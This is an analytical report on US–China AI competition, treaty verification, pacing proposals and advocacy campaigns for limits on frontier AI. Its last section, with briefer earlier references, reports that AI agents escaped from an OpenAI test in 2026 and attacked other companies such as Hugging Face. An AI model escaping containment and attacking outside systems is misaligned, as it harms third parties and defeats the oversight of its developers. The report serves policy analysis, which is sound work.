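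A government could also divide its chips among many small sites. At 2025 prices, a billion dollars would buy about 32 sites with a thousand chips each. If they could train one model together without losing any speed, they would reach 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. They would lose some speed because training needs fast connections between chips, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that developers are getting better at training across scattered sites. The draft would ban further research on this, but people would still have the knowledge they already have. Sales records might not reveal the chips either, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to one million H100s into China.

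The objection about inspectors is partly right. The draft treaty would require a country to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision to inspect a suspicious site, up to 20 times a year. But the Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to each inspection. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own sites, which is a serious weakness. The Council would also need both countries' agreement to rule that either had broken the treaty.

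A veto would look suspicious, and each country could still use its own spies and satellites. If one country found good evidence that the other was cheating, the draft treaty would let it act alone. But the ultimate threat would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state, so anyone who doubts that a president would order one has reason to doubt that the treaty would be enforced.

Scher and colleagues also count on whistleblowers, whom the draft would protect from punishment and offer asylum abroad. China would have to promise not to punish people who exposed its secret projects. A potential whistleblower in a Chinese military laboratory seems very unlikely to rely on that promise, and asylum would help only those who can get out.

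Some honest governments would also resist inspections. McBride and Thierer point out that AI companies refused to give even the first AI safety institutes early access to their models. Inspections raise a larger problem when the same data centre serves companies, spies and the armed forces. According to War on the Rocks, inspectors who checked the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and which sites do military work. A rival could also store the monitoring data and extract more secrets from it years later, as analysis improves.

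The technical solution would be to let inspectors see whether a country is complying without revealing anything else. War on the Rocks calls it "conjecture" whether this could work against a hostile state. The draft compromises by relying more on automatic monitoring and giving foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites. That would protect secrets but make it harder to check the sites most likely to house a secret project.

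Dossier's last objection is that only the United States would keep an agreement, as it claims happened with the Paris climate accord. The draft partly answers this by giving each side its own means of checking the other and by leaving existing chips in place. An American company could resume training soon after the government caught China cheating, so the United States would mainly lose the time during which China cheated undetected. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would still have given up its lead.

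Neither the United States nor China could easily prove now that it was complying. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two rival states that cannot directly see what the other is doing, and concludes that a state must be able to monitor its own AI industry before it can prove anything to a rival. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, report that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal body for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, while its British counterpart has nearly $90 million. China regulates its companies more strictly but divides the work among several agencies, none of which specialises in AI safety.

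Domestic licences, audits and registers of computing power would help make a treaty possible, and the United States could introduce them without waiting for China. An advocate can make this argument to someone who believes China will never sign.

RAND also finds that fear of a catastrophe would deter some cheating, but not by a state that mainly wanted to reach AGI first. Such a state would be deterred only if it expected others to catch and punish it. As AGI came closer, less time would remain for punishment, so even perfect monitoring would deter less. RAND recommends preparing penalties that would still matter after AGI arrives, but this idea is not yet developed enough for negotiators to put into a treaty.

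Small research projects are another unsolved problem, because a few people with ordinary computers might find a way to build AI that needs far fewer chips. Scher and colleagues admit their treaty would fail if they did.

### Should advocates say that verification is ready?

In September 2026 Sam Altman suggested that Trump and Xi could agree on AI and share a Nobel Peace Prize. "I don't think this is hard," he said, comparing the deal to "a one-page document". Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* answered "If only", because the two countries had held no official AI talks since 2024. By comparison, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has fifteen articles and leaves many definitions for later annexes.

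Much simpler arrangements have also proved difficult. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence", reported in mid-November that the planned system for exchanging warnings about serious AI incidents was not yet working. When Trump and Xi met that week, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Opponents can cite such facts against an advocate who calls a deal easy.

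Scher and colleagues are more careful, but their main claim is becoming outdated. They believe that their treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today", and the version published in July 2026 repeats this. The claim depends partly on their judgement that the models of August 2025 were too weak to contribute much to building superintelligence. If models can do that research, inspectors would have to monitor the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder, and perhaps impossible. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written after July's open letter from AI company employees, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. Anyone quoting the 2025 claim now should at least mention that the models have changed.

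Other advocates admit that verification is not ready and ask governments to develop it. Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the AI security firm Gladstone AI, made this argument to Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. Harris rules out a treaty because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to make an emergency deal after an AI accident that kills many people, but says the United States does not yet have the technology to check whether China has stopped. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm, but they want the government to develop verification so that it has the option to slow down.

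People who write for a wider public have also become franker. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), josefely aims to explain to supporters of a slowdown how hard it would be, then describes the best available tools. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and ten other Chinese and Western researchers promise to explore "the possibilities and limits" of cooperation.

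Opponents can quote these admissions, but saying that verification is not ready is a much weaker claim than saying that a limit is unverifiable by its nature. The lack of ready methods is a reason to fund research, and it justifies rejecting a treaty for good only if that research is bound to fail. The risk in admitting it is that governments could fund verification research for years without agreeing to any limit, while chips spread, algorithms improve and verification gets harder.

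The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) proposes avoiding this delay by slowing down first and using the time to build verification. But each country would then have to slow down before it could check on the other, and opponents refuse to take that risk.

Advocates can more easily defend limits that inspectors could already check. War on the Rocks considers an agreement under which each country would declare its largest training runs in advance, without having to cap them. Scher and colleagues suggest building up to their treaty in stages, starting with joint declarations and information sharing. An advocate could also say, accurately, that inspectors can confirm today that a known data centre is switched off, but cannot promise to find a thousand hidden chips. Few campaigners would use this as a slogan, but it would hold up in a debate with a well-informed opponent.

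## Can limits be defended in the language of competition?

Some advocates of limits accept the rivalry with China and argue that limits would serve the country that is ahead. They say the leader could use its advantage to work on safety or to force a deal, or could rely on each side's ability to wreck the other's projects. These proposals differ in what they require of China and in the purpose they assign to chip controls.

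### Spending the lead on safety

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. One was the attack on Hugging Face. The other was that recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry, and AI had advanced much faster since roughly the summer. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

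The evaluators in Amodei's first step could come from METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step alone and asked governments to require it of other companies. The second step is coordination among companies in democracies, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in this order.

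Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei as saying that any slowdown in democracies is "limited by the lead" their companies have over authoritarian regimes. If American companies slowed by more than that, he argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead and run the risks that the Americans were trying to avoid. Even if those projects avoided the risks, he thinks, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

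A bigger lead therefore allows a longer slowdown. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei's aim of keeping the lead "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need". His plan's export controls and measures against distillation and model theft are meant to protect that lead. He briefly raises a worldwide pause but considers an agreement on one unlikely. In his November follow-up, he welcomed the new US–China hotline for AI incidents and still wanted to pursue coordination "while also holding the line on export controls".

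Anthropic and the think tank IFP make a similar case. Anthropic had already described two scenarios for 2028, and judged that the United States would be more likely to engage China successfully on safety in the one where it had defended its advantage in computing power. IFP wants tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment to give the United States "more time and leverage" to manage the automation of AI research.

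The argument that limits help whoever is ahead also helps Anthropic, which Karpf points out is winning the commercial race, has had two profitable quarters in a row, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Shultz objects that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China don't care about losing control of AI, while crediting American companies with "carefully preventing" it. Shultz's objection is hard to dismiss, because Amodei's own case for slowing down rests on an American company's failure to prevent a loss of control.

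### How much time would the lead buy?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the US. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at about six and a half months. It also quotes David Sacks, who estimated six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

A lead of that size is shorter than the year or two Amodei wants. If American developers worked at half speed while China continued at full speed, China would close a gap of six and a half months in 13 months. In that time the Americans would have done six and a half months' worth of work instead of 13, gaining six and a half months for safety. With a gentler slowdown, China would catch up later, but the total time gained for safety would be the same. On these assumptions, using up the whole lead would provide between a quarter and a half of the time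 Amodei asks for.

China's speed probably depends on America's, because knowledge leaks from the leader to its followers. The calculation ignores this, so the lead would last longer than calculated. ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream, and estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind.

How a slowdown would affect the American lead depends on the kind of slowdown. ChinaTalk expects restrictions on research, such as a cap on computing power or on the use of AI to automate AI research, to cut a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. If companies instead kept building at full speed but held new models back for testing, the lead would probably survive and might even grow, because Chinese laboratories would have to wait for new models to learn from. But capabilities would keep growing just as fast inside the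 companies, which is Amodei's main concern. Unreleased models caused several of the incidents of 2026, and releasing them later would not have prevented those incidents.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, thinks that measuring the American lead in months of research overlooks its main advantage, computing power. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, a lead that would take China years to close. American companies could cap the computing power they use for research while keeping their chips and continuing to sell their existing models. ChinaTalk adds that each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that gave up many of its chips would fall back less than the number of chips suggests. If each step took ten times as much, for instance, a company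 that gave up half its chips would fall back by less than a third of a step.

Parrack calls his analysis preliminary, and he assumes that pacing would make AI safer. Estimates of the advantage in computing power also vary much more than estimates of the lead in months. 80,000 Hours puts the advantage at 16 times, and Anthropic has put it at 11. Jones (2026) notes that Anthropic's figure depends on the Chinese company Huawei producing only 2 to 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. She also cites a Chatham House analysis from April 2026 which argues that DeepSeek reached the frontier more through efficient methods than through computing power. If Chinese developers keep finding more efficient methods, the advantage will matter less than one would expect from the number of chips.

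If Parrack and ChinaTalk are broadly right, the United States could slow down somewhat without China's agreement. *America First*, a newsletter post, makes this case to readers who distrust global coordination, arguing that only one country can produce a frontier model. This is a strong reply to the claim that American restraint means losing. But it only supports a slowdown shorter than the American lead, and it makes chip controls more important because they protect that lead.

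### Bargaining from strength

Advocates who want a longer slowdown need China to slow down too. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (October 2026) start from the claim that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten China with throttling, meaning restricted trade, to bring it to a mutual deal.

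China would probably refuse a common speed limit because the country that is behind would lose its chance to overtake. Chinese officials also remember how the Cold War ended. A columnist recalls in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* telling a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

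Some invented numbers illustrate how a threat could change the decision. Suppose Beijing values leading in AI at 100, coming second at 0, and the protection from catastrophe that a deal would bring at 10.

| China's choice | Chance of leading | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No deal, trade continues | 30% | 30 |
| Deal that fixes the present order | 0% | 10 |
| No deal, trade throttled | 5% | 5 |
| Deal that lets China compete later | 25% | 35 |

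While trade continues, China is better off refusing a deal that keeps it second. The threat of throttling makes the same deal attractive, since 10 is better than 5. But once China could make enough chips of its own, its chance of overtaking would recover and it would be better off leaving. China would have reason to keep a deal that let it compete later, even without the threat, but the United States would have to accept a real chance of losing its lead.

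Computing power is the obvious thing to restrict. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that China is investing heavily in energy, talent and computing power, and "meaningfully lags only on compute". The largest estimate of what a threat could do comes from Saif Khan, a former American official who helped design the export controls. In ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*, he discusses his new think tank's projection that ending exports of chip-making tools now could leave China making about one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. That penalty would be enormous, but most of it would come years after the dangers that Amodei expects within months.

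Recent American policy makes the threat less believable. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) recounts how the two countries escalated their trade and technology restrictions in 2025, then negotiated to roll them back. By the end of the year, the Trump administration was holding off on new controls, even in response to Chinese cyberespionage, for fear of upsetting the truce. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes how Trump demanded 20 per cent of the revenue from certain chip sales to China and settled for 15. By December his administration had approved sales of a more capable chip, Nvidia's H200. After selling access to chips and showing that it fears retaliation, the administration would have trouble convincing Beijing that it would cut off trade for the sake of AI safety.

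It is also unclear how badly China wants the chips. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) claims that China doesn't want the chips on offer, while 80,000 Hours argues that Chinese AI could not keep up without American help. Both could be true if Chinese companies want foreign chips and the government would prefer that they buy Chinese ones. In that case, a threat would hurt the companies more than the officials who decide whether to sign.

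Carrying out the threat would weaken it for next time. *Lies, Damn lies, and So Long and Thanks for all the Sanctions*, a blog post on the export controls, quotes a warning from Christophe Fouquet, who runs ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines. He said the controls must not "completely frustrate a country" and so invite it to develop its own technology. For almost 30 years, he said, China accepted its reliance on ASML because it expected to have access. Fouquet has a commercial interest in selling machines, but a country that has already replaced a foreign supplier has less to fear from losing it.

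Bargaining with trade also conflicts with Amodei's plan. A threat gives China a reason to sign only if signing ends the threat, so the United States would have to offer trade in return. Amodei wants to keep trade controls in place during negotiations because they protect the lead that makes a slowdown feasible. An advocate who proposes both approaches should be able to say which controls the United States would lift if China agreed to a limit.

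### Deterrence instead of agreement

A large lead could also provoke an attack. Bauschard objects that the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants might convince Beijing that it must act soon or lose its chance. In a March 2025 report he cites, FP Analytics warned that China's leaders might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if they thought American companies were close to AGI.

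*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats this danger as a possible source of stability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, because its survival would be at risk whether the rival controlled the system or lost control of it. Any state that sought dominance should therefore expect sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and they think it already roughly describes the position of the AI powers.

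Deterrence of this kind needs no treaty, inspections or trust between rivals, because each state acts in its own defence. That makes it easier to justify to people who think China would cheat. But without a treaty defining in advance what is forbidden, each state decides for itself when a rival has gone too far. If AI improves gradually, there may be no obvious moment to act, and a state that strikes too early starts the war that the threat was meant to prevent. Deterrence also leaves each country free to develop AI as fast as it likes until its rivals become alarmed. A threat against bids for world dominance would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which came out of a company's test.

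A deal can include deterrence as a penalty for leaving. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows attacks on illegal chips as a last resort. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises a gentler version from Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development. Under his plan, if the agreement broke down, computing power built after it began would be destroyed, so neither side could use the deal to prepare a sprint. The United States and China could each hold a switch that disables the other's new chips, or they could build data centres in third countries, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Destroying those would kill no one and would be less likely to start a world war. The plan needs far more consent than pure deterrence does, and an American president would have to explain to voters why China could disable American chips.

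### How the argument sounds in Beijing

Within days of Amodei's essay, the Global Times published an editorial that, according to Reuters, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that only looked like a rational statement about safety. The editorial accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", protect American dominance, and shut China out of the global governance of AI.

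The charge is more than Chinese propaganda. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* had made the same comparison about an earlier essay, in which Amodei proposed that democracies share supply chains and deny them to adversaries. The editorial also argued that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", which suggests that the newspaper was not only trying to dismiss the danger.

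Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, doubts in a letter to The Straits Times (*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*) that China will negotiate after Amodei called it authoritarian and a "grave danger". He accepts that Amodei may be right about the threat and about export controls, and questions only how much emphasis on the threat is useful. He would stress what both sides stand to lose, as he thinks the United States and the Soviet Union did in their talks on limiting strategic weapons.

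Softer language would help only to a point, because Beijing opposed the chip controls long before the essay and would still object to them in a politely worded proposal. A limit designed to preserve the American lead has the same problem. An advocate can't credibly tell Washington that a speed limit would keep the United States ahead and tell Beijing that it would not keep China behind, since Chinese officials can read both statements. One possible compromise is a limit that lasts only until developers can show that they know how to control the systems they want to build. The United States would stay ahead during the dangerous period, and China would not have agreed to stay second permanently. Both governments would still worry about who would be better placed when the limit ended.

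### Does Washington require this language?

An advocate could reply that no limit would pass in Washington unless it were defended in terms of competition. Trump has said that he wants to keep the American lead over China, so a proposal to give up the lead would be rejected before anyone discussed safety. Scher and colleagues take the other approach and list the loss of that lead among the drawbacks of their proposed treaty, which is honest but gives opponents an easy quotation.

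The reception of Amodei's essay shows that tough language on China is not enough. Trump brushed aside calls for a slowdown the day after it appeared. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) acknowledges that Amodei sees the danger of letting China gain an advantage, but rejects his plan. It raises two objections that a promise to stay ahead of China does not address: that large companies can absorb the cost of complying with rules more easily than new competitors, and that an international regime could bring in foreign restrictions on speech.

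It is harder to say whether such language is necessary, because nobody knows how Washington would have received the same plan without it. The administration agreed to the incident hotline after loosening the rules on chip sales to China, so cooperation evidently does not always require tighter controls. But the hotline does not limit anyone's AI, and a government may demand much more reassurance before it accepts a limit on how fast it develops AI.

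Hostile language could also reduce support for advocates at home. Falcucci cites a study that found that describing adversaries negatively makes the public more resistant to cooperating with them against common threats. He notes that the study concerned the public, not the leaders who make the decisions. If the effect holds for AI, an advocate who stresses the Chinese threat to get people to consider the first two steps of Amodei's plan may make both Americans and Beijing less willing to accept the third.

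### Cooperation without trust or slowing down

A narrower argument avoids most of this conflict. In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that the United States has a security interest in working with China on AI safety even if it does not trust China, share its best models or slow down. An AI-driven cyberattack could spread through other countries, shared software and supply chains before anyone contained it. Both countries are exposed to this danger, so each gains from helping to stop an incident, whoever caused it.

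Zhang and Du recognise that even this cooperation has drawbacks. A laboratory that reports a failure makes everyone else safer, but it suffers the embarrassment itself and may show attackers where it is weak. Still, neither country has to give up its place in the race. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would also let both countries keep competing, and Amodei told CBS News that America and China could probably agree on one. According to the Townhall column, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has named weaponisation and runaway AI as two risks that need both leaders' attention.

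The race argument has little force against cooperation of this kind, because nobody has to hold back. For the same reason, this cooperation would not give researchers the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Zhang and Du accept this limitation because they do not think the two countries can slow the race. A campaigner who does want to slow it can use their argument to get American and Chinese officials talking, but will need a different one to persuade them to slow down.

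## Which campaigns made the case, and how did governments respond?

Since 2023, advocates have organised five main kinds of campaign for limits on frontier AI. The table compares them, including how their supporters answer the question opponents nearly always raise, "What about China?"

| Campaign | What supporters ask for | Who speaks | Whom they address | Their answer on China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
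| Pause letter (March 2023) | Six months or more without training systems stronger than GPT-4 | More than 30,000 signatories | AI laboratories | All laboratories should stop, voluntarily |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (September 2025) | International red lines by the end of 2026 | Former heads of state, Nobel laureates, scientists | Governments | The same lines for every developer; some Chinese scientists have signed |
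| Superintelligence statement (October 2025) | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Scientists, celebrities, former officials, the public | Nobody by name | None in the text |
| Treaty campaigns, such as ControlAI and PauseAI | An international ban or pause | Campaigners and some lawmakers | Governments and lawmakers | Bring China into the treaty, and deter countries that stay out |
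| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | Tools for slowing down, in case the world needs them | Employees of frontier companies | The US government | No country should have to slow down alone |

None of these campaigns is aimed mainly at Beijing, although most of them need its consent.

The laboratories ignored the 2023 letter, according to EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*, a wiki page on the movement. No laboratory could be sure the others would stop too, and most later campaigners turned to governments, which can compel companies.

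The Future of Life Institute organised its *Statement on Superintelligence* to show how many people already oppose a rush to build it. The statement has drawn more than 70,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the prince, the AI pioneer Hinton and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon among the first to sign. Miotti writes in Persuasion that Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also called for the ban. The statement mentions no country, so people who disagree about China could all sign it, but it gives them no shared answer to the claim that there is a race with China to win.

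The organisers of the red lines campaign sought out people with experience of governing. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) describes the signatories as coming from economics, human rights and diplomacy as well as AI science. The supporters quoted on the campaign's website include Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons.

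PauseAI has the most direct answer on China. In its *Theory of Change*, the group explains that politicians might refuse to slow their own country down even if they understood the danger, because they want the economic and strategic benefits of leading. It concludes, "We need an international pause. That's the whole point of our movement." Miotti also addresses countries that refuse to join, which he says members of the agreement could deter with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. He counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who have warned of extinction and called for binding limits. Their political support is real, but they cannot bind developers in California or Hangzhou.

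### A ban or a slower pace?

*Pacing the Frontier* made the mildest request of the five campaigns and won the most support inside the industry. It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, the day it appeared, and 1,224 a day later. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, Axios reported.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, credits the wording for much of this success. The signatories asked only for preparation, wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and left the danger of extinction vague, so people who doubted that a slowdown was necessary could sign. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed because he thought it negligent to have no plan, though he didn't know whether or when anyone would need to slow down.

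Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty, complained that the signatories had softened their message. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising its potential to improve commutes. He wanted the signatories to write that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz prefers that wording too, but believes the statement would have lost many signatures if it had included the word "stop".

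He is probably right about the signatures. But it's unclear whether the milder wording did more good, because nobody knows how the White House would have answered a blunter letter from fewer people. Despite the careful wording, opponents treated a request to prepare as a demand to slow down, as Mowshowitz noticed within a day. In September, Amodei stressed that pacing would not mean halting training or technical progress, but Trump still replied that restrictions would help China.

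A mild request is also easier for a government to satisfy without changing anything. The US government could fund a research programme on pacing tools and truthfully say it had done what the signatories asked. A government asked for a ban has to accept or refuse, and in 2026 the United States would almost certainly have refused.

### Insiders or outsiders?

Axios reported that co-founders and chief scientists had joined a cause that once belonged to AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres. Fortune (2026) lists the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, among the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. These people know what unreleased models can do, so opponents can't easily accuse them of ignorance.

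Support was uneven, though. On the evening of the launch, the researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures with each company's staff numbers on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Half of these signatures came from Anthropic, whose chief executive later published the most detailed plan for pacing. Musk's xAI was notably absent. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories stayed anonymous, which makes them less useful as public witnesses. But the organisers seem to have focused on senior people, and Mowshowitz points out that far more than 4 per cent of the best-known names signed.

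Industry insiders who call for limits also face questions about their motives. David Sacks said Amodei's call smacked of "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape the rules to keep out newer rivals. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, questioned the motives behind pacing too. Trump made nearly the opposite complaint, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", The Straits Times reported.

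These two objections cannot both be right about the same rules, since rules that bankrupted the leading companies would not protect them from competitors. Advocates can point this out, but Sacks's objection is still serious because, as The Blaze also argued, rules burden small companies more than large ones. The best reply would be to propose rules that apply only to the largest developers.

Opponents also accuse outsiders, who have no shares in AI companies to protect, of hidden interests. Dossier's *Bernie's Beijing Panel and the Horseshoe AI Doomers* calls Humans First, a group Bannon promotes, "astroturf", meaning a campaign that rich donors fund and pass off as a grassroots movement.

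It is unclear how much either kind of advocate can influence a president, and two readers of Mowshowitz's post disagreed about it. One compared the signatories to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons, who had little say over the weapons even though they had built them. The other, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that politicians know they cannot judge the danger, so a credible public letter gives them cover to act.

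### Sanders, Bannon and the Chinese scientists

Some organisers have tried to unite the left and the right. In March 2026 Max Tegmark, the physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, presented a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" and publicised Bannon's signature. Barrett (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* that Sanders and Bannon agreed in September that unchecked AI is dangerous and that Washington is moving too slowly. Such an alliance makes it harder to dismiss limits as one party's cause. It has not yet produced a law, and in September Congress was still divided and inactive on AI regulation.

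On 29 April, Sanders held a 75-minute discussion at the Capitol with Tegmark and the Montreal researcher David Krueger. Zeng Yi and Xue Lan joined by video from China. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that all four guests thought prominent warnings were not overstated, including Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity. Xue called international efforts to govern AI fragmented, and blamed tension between the United States and China and uncertainty about the risks.

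Critics attacked Bernie Sanders's discussion with Chinese AI experts before it took place. Fox News' *Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* (2026) quoted Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, who respected Sanders's concerns about AI but said that Americans should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" to discuss them. Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican, complained that Sanders was offering China a say in American rules just after China had blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus and stopped its founders from leaving the country. A conservative commentator called Sanders a communist.

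The critics had a point about the guests. Xue chairs a national committee on AI governance under China's science ministry, and Zeng has ties to the same committee, so neither is an independent academic in the American sense. But anyone who wants an agreement with the Chinese government has to talk to people close to it. A Chinese scientist with no official ties would have drawn less criticism but also had less influence in Beijing.

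Sanders had made himself easier to criticise with a bill that he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed a wider set of rules, whatever China did in the meantime. Dossier accused the people around Sanders and Bannon of promoting "unilateral disarmament". That phrase is a poor description of a discussion about international cooperation, but it fits a construction ban in one country better. Sanders sponsored the bill and hosted the panel within two months, which allowed critics to present them as one plan.

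Sanders answered his critics, who included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, by telling reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). In November, Bessent himself presented an understanding with Xi about military AI as a major achievement of Trump's trip to Asia.

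So the political risk depends heavily on who is talking. A president who restricts chip sales and boasts of leading China can negotiate with Xi without looking weak, while a socialist senator gets called a communist for a video call. That accusation also let critics avoid addressing whether the scientists were right. Sanders still arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) names three speakers: Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. None of the three is Chinese, but nobody has shown that the criticism in April was the reason.

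### A treaty first, or rules at home?

PauseAI puts the international agreement first, because a country that stops alone may fall behind. Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home while it works for an international ban. Waiting for a treaty may mean years with no rules at all, but advocates who start with a domestic ban have to defend it against the full race argument until other countries join.

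Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, proposes starting with stronger domestic transparency rules that require companies to tell the public and policymakers about training, internal use of new models, the pace of progress and the risks. He also wants to build the capacity for international agreements that each side can verify. He considers this urgent because many experts think an intelligence explosion is plausible within two years. Reporting rules slow a company down very little, so the race argument has little force against them.

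Tim Fist, who co-wrote the recommendations on verification described earlier, would also start with transparency, government expertise and better enforcement of chip export controls. Mowshowitz agrees but warns against doing only those things, because diplomacy takes time. Geoff Penington, another signatory from OpenAI, expects antitrust law to hinder a coordinated slowdown. Even American companies that want to slow down together may therefore need their own government's help before any treaty exists.

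### From the letter to Trump's refusal

In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and attacked other companies. Other laboratories later reported similar incidents. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. A day later, Altman said he had talked with White House officials about the "need" to slow AI development.

Amodei's essay on pacing followed on 12 September. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported it, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that he agreed. Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, was the main dissenter among the industry's leaders. He had dismissed the risks of AI as overblown.

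Trump refused within two days. On 14 September he phoned in to a Los Angeles conference while Huang was speaking and told the audience that robots were not going to take over the world. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms* quotes a post in which he complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China", and used his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

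However, Trump accepted a need for some regulation, according to Mejor Informado's Argentine report *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA y prioriza la competencia*. In the same post about the conspiracy, he wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. His administration had used some of that power earlier in the year when, according to Miotti, it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models, which forced Anthropic to disable both. Trump was evidently willing to restrict frontier AI when he saw a threat to national security, but he objected to slowing its development.

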